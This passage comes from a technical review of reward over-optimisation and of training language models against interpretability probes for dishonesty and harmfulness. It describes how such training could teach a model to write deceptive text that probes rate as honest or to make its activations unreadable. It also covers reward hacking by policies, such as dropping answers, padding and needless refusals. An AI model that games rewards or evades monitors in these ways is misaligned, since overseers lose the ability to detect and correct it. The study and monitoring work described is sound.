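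*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this research without endorsing its use in leading models. It argues that all training applies pressure to some proxy, and that experiments are needed to find out whether activations are a more fragile proxy than behaviour. The post expresses more concern about methods that refit the probe repeatedly during training, which could push a model towards representations that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably train a new one afterwards.

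Goodfire's results only partly answer the critics. Because the probes still worked after training, the company concludes in its summary of *Features as Rewards* that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't support that comparison, because the probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the policy got no reward for changing its own representations. The experiment does show that 360 steps of training did not incidentally make the probes useless, which is a weaker but still useful finding.

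Factual errors are also a favourable case because Gemma could often earn the reward honestly, by correcting what it knew and retracting what it didn't. The critics worry mainly about deception, where a model may have learned to benefit from the behaviour that the detector is meant to catch. A frozen scorer would still give such a model no direct reward for hiding its activations, but the model could learn to write deceptive text that the scorer rates as honest. Probes for factual errors stayed accurate, but this is little evidence about whether a probe for deception would detect such text.

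## Probes on the trained model itself

Goodfire's probes read a frozen copy of the model, so training could not change how they scored a given text. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen removed that protection in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). Their probes read the activations of the model being trained, and the gradient passes through the probes. With fixed probes, the scores improved but the model's behaviour changed little. The behaviour changed substantially when the researchers refitted the probes after every step.

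The researchers include the probe score in a training loss and differentiate that loss directly, rather than using reinforcement learning. Their method follows only the part of the gradient that changes the scores of existing text, whereas Goodfire's training followed only the part that changes the text. Behaviour can still change, because the activations that a probe reads also influence the words that come next.

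The experiment is relevant to over-optimisation because a probe is a learned proxy, training pushes its score in one direction, and the researchers measured behaviour separately. Training also optimises the probe's score more directly than it would if the score were used as a reward.

### The loss

The researchers trained probes to detect dishonesty in one experiment and harmfulness in another. A probe gives each token $t$ of a response a score $z_t$, which is above zero when the probe detects the property. With a single probe, the loss over a set $T$ of tokens is

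$$L=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max(0,\;1+z_t)\;+\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6. A token that scores −1 or lower adds nothing, so its term in the sum no longer pushes the score down during training.

The second term is a KL penalty that compares the original model, $p_{\text{base}}$, with the trained one, $p_\theta$. It applies to a separate pool of everyday requests, whereas an ordinary KL penalty applies to the policy's own responses to the training prompts. It therefore protects general ability without directly discouraging the intended changes in behaviour on the training prompts.

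Some runs used one linear probe per layer. Others used a group of 16, which flagged a token if any member detected the property. The researchers also tried non-linear versions of both.

### Fixed and refitted probes

The researchers compared fixed and refitted probes only for harmfulness. They used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B modified to no longer refuse harmful requests. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign responses, then trained each model for up to 50 steps. From each run they kept the least harmful checkpoint that retained at least 95% of the model's average score on three benchmarks of general ability.

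The table shows how harmful an AI judge found the responses to 40 new requests, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Probes in the loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear, fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One linear, refitted | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 non-linear, fixed | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 non-linear, refitted | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on the prompts used to track training. Refitted probes did far better, whether they continued from their previous weights, as in the table, or started from scratch at each step. The individual figures are less certain than this difference. Another evaluation of the same Llama checkpoints on the same 40 requests gave 0.35 instead of 0.22 for the refitted linear probe, and 0.58 instead of 0.53 for the fixed one.

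An earlier experiment also found little benefit from a fixed probe. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained a 1B model on toxic comments with a fixed probe in the loss. Afterwards 35% of its responses were toxic, compared with 38% without the probe. In a separate run, they used the probe only before training, to choose the better and worse of the original model's responses for DPO, and toxicity fell from 23% to 14%.

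Less harmful responses were not necessarily better, because the loss specifies what to avoid but does not reward coherence. At the selected checkpoints with refitted probes, at most 1% of responses were explicit refusals. Some responses moved to a harmless subject, others only appeared to comply, and many degenerated into repetition, especially with Mistral. One consisted of an introductory line followed by the numbers from 1 to 61. Such text counts as a success under a harmfulness score, but would have received no reward under Goodfire's legibility check.

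The 95% rule also guarantees only an average. Instruction-following scores fell by 0.01 to 0.07 in all four refitted runs in the table, although a test with 100 prompts can't measure such small differences reliably.

### Honesty under pressure

The honesty experiment used Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, which produced coherent responses. The researchers fitted the probes to examples of honest answers and of lies told on instruction. The model wrote 16 responses at each of 30 steps, 480 in all. The loss combined probes from 16 layers.

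They measured the result with MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked plainly what it believes and then pressured to say something else. An answer counts as dishonest if it contradicts the stated belief. On 100 prompts, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, to 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and to 0.75 with 16 linear probes. General ability stayed close to the original model's.

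In one prompt, the user demands a "forceful article" proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented a declassified memo and a whistleblower. The model trained with 16 non-linear probes replied that there was no credible evidence for the claim, but it also falsely wrote that museum staff had initially mislabelled the first skeleton as *Diplodocus*. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own belief, not whether everything it writes is accurate. It also gives no credit for doing what the user asked, even though a user might have a good reason to want a one-sided article.

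The true gains are probably somewhat smaller than the measured ones, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts they used to score it. This selection is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.47 to 0.75, but each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so luck could account for much of the difference between the kinds of probe. The best checkpoints with one linear probe and with 16 non-linear ones came at steps 17 and 18. No later checkpoint within the limit on lost ability scored higher, which could be early over-optimisation or just noise.

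The paper reports no honesty runs with fixed probes, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from refitting.

### Whether a new probe still works

Critics fear that training against probes will produce models in which no probe can detect the targeted property. To test this, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.99 before training and 0.98 or 0.99 afterwards. For harmfulness, it was 0.88 and 0.89 in the two original models and between 0.85 and 0.90 in the trained ones.

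These results come from held-out examples of the same kind as the probes' own training data. On MASK, training barely reduced the AUROC, from 0.73 to between 0.69 and 0.72, but a probe scoring 0.73 would already have been a weak check on dishonesty under pressure. The main test also used existing labelled responses, so it doesn't show that a new probe would detect the trained model's remaining lies.

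*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* predicted that regularly refitting the probe would make this kind of training more effective but would eventually make models hard to probe. The harmfulness results support the first prediction. The second has not been properly tested, because the post considered refitting the probe every 100 steps and these runs lasted at most 50. The one sign of trouble was that some later layers became harder to read when the researchers refitted probes from scratch at every step.

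The outcome also depends on the training objective. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a loss that made a model's activations more similar to a reconstruction built from a probe's output. Even newly trained probes were less accurate afterwards, because the training had removed the information from the activations.

### What refitting repairs

Training changes the model's activations, so a fixed probe can start to misclassify a lie it used to classify correctly. Suppose a labelled lie scores 1 at the start and −1.2 after ten steps. Its loss has fallen from 2 to 0, although its text is the same. If refitting the probe restores the score to 1, the loss returns to 2 and the lie again contributes to the training updates.

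A probe's readings can become outdated even when nobody trains the model against it. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a model learned to code through reinforcement learning with no probe in its reward. A fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the drop.

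Collecting new human comparisons during training, like refitting a probe, updates a proxy to match the current model, but it also adds new texts and labels. When OpenAI collected comparisons of its newer summaries in 2020, labellers judged kinds of text that the reward model had not seen. Refitting a probe updates the activations but keeps the old texts and labels. This can correct the probe's scores for a familiar kind of lie after the model's representation of it has changed, but the probe must still extrapolate if the model starts to mislead people in a way that no labelled example covers. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) argues that a policy under optimisation naturally produces the responses its reward model misjudges, which makes them useful training examples. Refitting on old texts leaves those examples out.

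Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) provide the closest parallel for an ordinary reward model, in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They retrained the reward model on its original comparisons, but gave more weight to those whose responses had become more likely under the current policy. If both responses in a comparison have become twice as likely, the comparison in principle counts four times as much, though they flattened the weights heavily to reduce noise. With a 1B policy that summarised posts, the win rate under a gold reward model rose from 62.9% to 73.6%.

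Much of that gain may have come from another change. Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, as Goodfire did. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting old labels therefore seems to account for only part of the headline gain.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that collecting new labels reduces over-optimisation but doesn't remove it. They ran four rounds of training, each with new comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the peak should grow in proportion to the number of rounds, but the gains levelled off after about three. The best results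 came from training each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from its original weights. Policies that continued from a badly over-optimised predecessor usually failed to recover, which is a reason to update the reward model before over-optimisation becomes severe.

### What refitting costs

Refitting a probe requires much less computation than retraining a reward model. Ackermann and colleagues retrained their reward model once per 100,000 training samples because they considered it infeasible to do so after every policy update. A linear probe on an 8B model has only about 4,000 weights, so most of the computation goes into running the current model over the labelled texts again to get new activations. In the discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one participant expected the engineering to be very disruptive in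 a large training system, while another estimated that it would take a few days' work.

Refitting also makes scores harder to compare over time, because a change may come from the model or from the new probe. In an extreme example, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested one model under 14 instructions. Probes refitted for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth. A fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. A developer who refits the training probe therefore needs a separate measure of progress.

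### From a loss to a reward

The advantage of refitting may not carry over to reinforcement learning. It was large in an experiment where the gradient acted directly on the probe's scores. An ordinary reward does not involve such a gradient, so refitting may have less to correct. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a LessWrong post, mentions a reinforcement learning study in which periodically retraining the probes made no substantial difference to honesty.

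Other researchers do update proxies during reinforcement learning. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that adapts to the policy's changing activations. It aims to address failures such as a policy that collapsed after learning that apologies earned high scores. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, but reports that earlier online methods of this kind also eventually collapsed. Its method avoided collapse by adding a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal, so frequent reward model updates alone may not be enough to prevent it.

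The probe experiment is also small, covering three models of at most 14 billion parameters. The same AI judge, DeepSeek v4 Flash, scored both the honesty answers and the harmfulness results in the table. Human ratings would be especially useful for the harmfulness runs, where the judge's score doesn't show whether a response is a thoughtful refusal or a list of numbers.

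## Detecting over-optimisation during training

Over-optimisation is easy to recognise after training, when researchers have gold scores for every saved version of the policy. During training, developers mostly watch the proxy reward, which rises whether the answers are getting better or worse. To stop in time, they need a second measurement that training does not distort.

### A legal model that stopped answering

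In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy was a hand-written formula, not a learned reward model. It counts citations, legal jargon and words, then converts each count to a number of standard deviations from the starting model's average. Each of these numbers is capped at 3, and the reward is their sum, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The reward does not depend on whether the answer is right, wrong or missing.

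The table shows three early checkpoints of the 476-step run. The researchers measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions, and the surface-style score is one of three diagnostics they tested.

| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy | Surface-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 0.890 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 0.916 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 0.937 |

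The drop at step 30 is only five questions and could be chance. By step 45 the model had lost 14 correct answers out of 42, a little over two standard errors. A developer watching this test would therefore have had reason to stop less than a tenth of the way through training.

On a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 before training, no better than guessing, to 0.072 afterwards. Nearly all of the drop came from missing answers. The model was instructed to end with a line stating yes or no, and the share of responses with such a line fell from 90% to 11%. Average length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, against a limit of 256, so many responses were probably cut off before the answer. The model may also have learned to avoid giving a definite answer. Sahoo and Shenk could separate these explanations by testing the trained model with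 a higher limit.

The first diagnostic is a running correlation between the proxy reward and a true reward, which is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer. A correlation near 1 would mean high-scoring responses tend to be right. The correlation stayed around zero and ended at −0.02. This correctly indicates that the proxy was nearly unrelated to correctness, but it can't show when the answers got worse.

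The second diagnostic, the regret gap, compares how far the two rewards have risen:

$$\text{gap}_t=(P_t-P_0)-\alpha\,(T_t-T_0)$$

Here $P$ and $T$ are smoothed averages of the proxy and true rewards, and $\alpha$ converts the true reward to the proxy's scale. If $\alpha$ is 2 and the proxy has risen by 1.5 while the true reward has risen by 0.2, the gap is 1.1, which is about what it was at the end of the real run.

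Sahoo and Shenk fit $\alpha$ on the first 10% of training, assuming that the two rewards still move together during this period. All three checkpoints in the table fall within it, and accuracy was already dropping while the proxy rose. If the rewards move in opposite directions during this period, $\alpha$ comes out negative, and a later fall in the true reward makes the gap smaller.

The true reward is also a poor signal here because it treats not answering as equal to guessing. During training, the share of questions the model got right fell from 50% to 7%, but the average reward fell only from 0.10 to 0.03 because the share it got wrong also fell, from 40% to 4%.

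The surface-style score combines the same three counts as the proxy into a number between 0 and 1. In practice it mostly measures length, and it had little room to rise because it was already 0.84 before training. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic should not share features with the reward it monitors. The problem would have shown up in two simpler figures, the share of responses that contain an answer and the average response length as a fraction of the limit.

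### What each measurement needs and misses

| Measurement | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge on held-out prompts | A judge that plays no part in training, and many prompts | Errors that the judge shares with the proxy |
| Blind human ratings | Trained raters who don't know which checkpoint wrote a response | Faults that raters can't see, and qualities they overvalue |
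| Disagreement between reward models | Two or more models trained independently | Errors that all of them share |
| KL divergence | The starting policy's probabilities | Whether a change is good or bad |
| Trends in length and style | A program that counts | Anything nobody thought to count |

A held-out judge comes closest to measuring the gold reward, but small declines take many comparisons to detect. If a developer compares each checkpoint with the same fixed set of responses, detecting a ten-point drop in win rate at two standard errors takes about 200 comparisons per checkpoint, and a five-point drop takes about 800. Overall preferences can also be less sensitive than counts of a specific error. In Goodfire's evaluation, a blind comparison did not show the fall in false claims.

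Human raters can notice problems that nobody has written a test for, as OpenAI's expert testers did with GPT-4o, but they can't see every fault. In the legal run, the trained model cited a case called *Boxx v. Long* five times in 84 responses. An automatic check accepted all 12 case names it found because it required only that each party's name have at least three letters. A rater without a case database might do no better.

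To use disagreement as a monitor, a developer can train two reward models on separate halves of the comparisons, as Go and colleagues did, then optimise against one and use the other only for scoring. If the second score lags well behind the first, the policy is probably exploiting quirks of the first model. If both rise together, the policy may have improved, or it may be exploiting an error that both models share, of the kind Eisenstein and colleagues described.

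Over-optimisation does not begin at a fixed KL divergence. In the legal run, accuracy had fallen by a third when the logged divergence was 0.007. If that figure is a per-token average, as training software often reports, the total for a 150-token response would be about 1. OpenAI's successful summarisation policies reached much higher divergences.

Length is easy to track and often informative. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with a fixed set. One reinforcement learning method made a 3B model's responses 47% longer and raised its win rate from 15.8% to 26.4%. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.5% to 21.4%, so length accounts for over two-fifths of the apparent gain. But a policy can exploit a reward without writing more, as Arunkumar and colleagues found with padded explanations.

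### Why accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough

Before training, developers usually test a reward model on labelled examples. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how a reward model can pass this test and still train a policy to do the wrong thing. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that judges each attempt from camera images. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time.

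In some failures, the robot opened the upper drawer instead. Robometer scored successes above these failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The table shows each outcome's initial share and how that share changed during training, in percentage points. The last column comes from runs that used the simulator's exact record of task completion as the reward.

| Outcome | Share at start | Average Robometer score | Change with Robometer | Change with exact reward |
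|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer opened | 17.2% | 0.64 | +10.2 | +13.9 |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14.1% | 0.61 | +10.9 | +1.6 |
| Other failures | 68.7% | 0.18 | −21.1 | −15.5 |

The 85% figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure, and wrong-drawer attempts make up only 17% of failures:

$$0.17\times 0.54+0.83\times 0.91\approx 0.85$$

Robometer looked accurate because most failures were easy to recognise, but training then made the difficult kind more common. If we use each kind's share of failures at the end of training and assume Robometer handles each kind as well as before, the same calculation gives about 0.79. Optimisation makes well-rewarded mistakes more frequent, but a fixed test set still weights each mistake by how often it occurs in that set.

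Luo and colleagues explain the result using the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which Shapira and colleagues also used to study sycophancy. Under light optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average of the outcomes it competes with. Here the overall average was 0.32. Successes scored 0.32 above it and wrong-drawer attempts 0.29 above it, so both should become more common at similar rates. Wrong-drawer attempts could therefore increase even though Robometer scored them slightly lower than successes.

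The success rate, the obvious gold reward, went up, so this is not over-optimisation in the strict sense, and a developer who tracked only that rate would have missed the problem. The KL divergence wouldn't have revealed it either, since policies trained with Robometer ended about as far from the starting policy as those trained on rewards that did not cause the problem. The behaviour also carried over to a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials with the starting policy and 24% with the Robometer-trained ones.

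The explanation leads to a check developers can run before training. They collect attempts from the starting policy, sort them by outcome, and compare the average score for each outcome. Luo and colleagues applied this check in nine studies. In all nine, it correctly predicted whether training would make wrong-object failures more common than training with the exact reward did. They made seven of the predictions in advance. In one task, the robot had to stack a particular cube, and the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

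The check needed at most 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a training run. A developer could do the equivalent for a language model by sorting the starting policy's responses into categories such as correct, padded and flattering, and seeing which kinds of bad response score above average. The developer must think of the right categories, and the starting policy must already produce some examples of each. The outcome of strong optimisation also depends on the highest scores in each category, which an average may not reflect.

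### Following individual features

Sparse features might reveal an exploit that nobody has thought to count. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from 13 versions of a model, made up of the starting model and its later checkpoints. Sharing one autoencoder lets researchers follow the same feature through the whole run, whereas separately trained autoencoders would number their features differently.

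The 1.5B model was learning mathematics, with a reward for correct answers in a required format. The features that grew with the reward mostly concerned layout. One that activates on paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward, and one that marks new reasoning steps had 0.92. In separate grading, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Most of the early gain in reward therefore came from better formatting.

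Training rewarded that format, so this was not an exploit, but the same method could show a policy becoming more apologetic or verbose. The correlations alone are weak evidence because, with 13 checkpoints and more than 12,000 features, any feature that grows steadily will correlate with a reward that also grows steadily. Du and colleagues got stronger evidence by adding the amplified features to the starting model's activations, which raised its rate of correct, properly formatted answers to 19.2% without any training.

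The method is also retrospective, because the autoencoder is trained on the finished run. A developer could train an autoencoder on the starting policy and apply it to each new checkpoint, but it might have no feature for behaviour that appears later. Early checkpoints would matter most, because about 86% of the growth in features happened in the first 50 steps.

Activations may also separate exploitative responses from normal ones without any named features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, whose reward model had learned to favour apologies, sorted responses by hand into exploitative and normal ones. The paper then compared the average activations in the model's last layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. The similarity averaged 0.67 among exploitative responses, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups.

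A detector could use that difference, but the researchers did not build or test one. They also don't say whether the exploitative responses were the apologetic ones. If those responses shared an obvious phrase or were unusually long, a simple text search or length check might separate the groups just as well.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, infer the reward from the policy's behaviour. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained policy and four from the starting policy, and train a new model to pick out the trained policy's response. Like DPO, the method uses the fact that a policy trained under a KL penalty implies a reward. With a penalty strength of 1, a response that has become eight times as likely must have a reward about 2.1 higher than one whose probability has not changed. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations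 of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals.

A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into contributions from separate features. Beigi and colleagues flag a feature if its contribution in known examples of exploitation is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For example, if a feature usually contributes 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and contributes 0.30 in the known examples, it is four standard deviations above its usual level and is flagged.

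The flagged features were tested on three problems: a synthetic form of over-optimisation, excessive length and needless refusals. The table shows the chance that each score ranks a randomly chosen exploitative response above a randomly chosen normal one.

| Problem | Proxy reward | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
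| Needless refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the problem, so it is better at finding more cases of a known exploit than at discovering a new one. Beigi and colleagues use it only after training. A developer could apply it to saved checkpoints during a run, but would have to reconstruct the reward for each one.

### Whether a feature's contribution is a cause

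Adding up contributions is quick, but a large contribution doesn't always mean a large effect. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the two in Skywork and ArmoRM, two open reward models with 8 billion parameters. The score is a weighted sum of activations, and each of a model's 64 internal components adds to those activations, so one can calculate its contribution. To measure a component's causal effect, Nadaf replaced its activations on the better response with those from the worse response and recorded how far the score moved.

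Components' contributions were a poor guide to their effects. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. For Skywork's helpfulness scores, the largest contributions came from the last three layers, while the largest effects came from the first two. Calculating contributions takes about 10 seconds per pair of responses and the causal test takes about 30 minutes, so it is very tempting to rely on contributions during training.

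The evidence is thin, because Nadaf ran the causal test on only one pair of responses for each of three qualities. Some disagreement is also expected, because replacing an early component changes the input to every later one, so its effect can be large even if it adds little to the score directly. Nadaf suggests that late components have small effects because other parts of the network compensate. That can't fully explain the last component's small effect, since only a normalisation step follows it. Some of the disagreement may come from how the test swaps activations.

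Nadaf did not test sparse features, and the result only partly applies to them. Beigi and colleagues split the activations into features immediately before the final weighted sum, so removing a feature changes the reconstructed score by exactly that feature's contribution. The same is true of Zhang and colleagues' reward model, which computes the score directly as a weighted sum of features. It is still uncertain which property of a response activates a given feature, and whether a policy would exploit that property.

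When Beigi and colleagues retrained the policy with a penalty on the flagged features, the gap between proxy and gold rewards in the synthetic test fell from 1.86 to 0.41, and the gold reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38. A stronger KL penalty reduced the gap only to 1.42 and raised the gold reward to 3.78. The flagged features therefore seem to have contributed to over-optimisation, at least where the researchers already had examples of it.

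### How to compare a feature-based reward with an ordinary one

A fair test would fit both rewards to the same set of human comparisons, using the same underlying language model. It would then use each reward to train a copy of the same policy, with the same prompts and optimiser. It should also rescale each reward so that its scores for the starting policy's responses have mean 0 and variance 1. Otherwise, a reward with more widely spread scores would push the policy harder at the same penalty strength, and its policy might deteriorate sooner for that reason alone.

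The gold judge should share no labels with either reward, which rules out a reward model trained on the same collection of comparisons and the AI that labelled the data for a set of probes. Blind human ratings at a few checkpoints would show whether the judge is reliable on heavily optimised responses. The judge should also score specific failures separately, such as false claims, missing answers and padding, because the CriticHack robot improved on average while one kind of failure became more common.

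Training has to continue well past the peak in gold reward. If only one policy peaks, the other should train until its KL divergence is at least twice the value at which the first peaked. Researchers must always measure this divergence from the original policy, even if the penalty uses a more recent one. They should choose the best checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another, to avoid overstating either reward's results.

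Comparing rewards requires several random seeds. When Yang and colleagues repeated one of their medical runs, the two averages differed by 3.1 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2. With that much variation, five seeds per reward would be enough to distinguish a 3-point difference from chance, but not a 1-point difference.

Researchers should plot the gold reward against KL divergence and, separately, against the proxy reward. If the feature-based reward produces a higher peak on the KL plot, it leads to a better policy. If the peak comes later but is no higher, the reward has only delayed the decline, which still gives developers more room for error. If the curves match on the KL plot but differ on the proxy plot, the policies are equally good, but one reward overstates its policy's quality more than the other.

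The same runs could also test the measurements that take fewer resources. Researchers would record response length, disagreement between reward models and the growth of individual features at every checkpoint. They would then count how many steps before the peak in gold reward each measurement gave a warning, and how often it gave false warnings.
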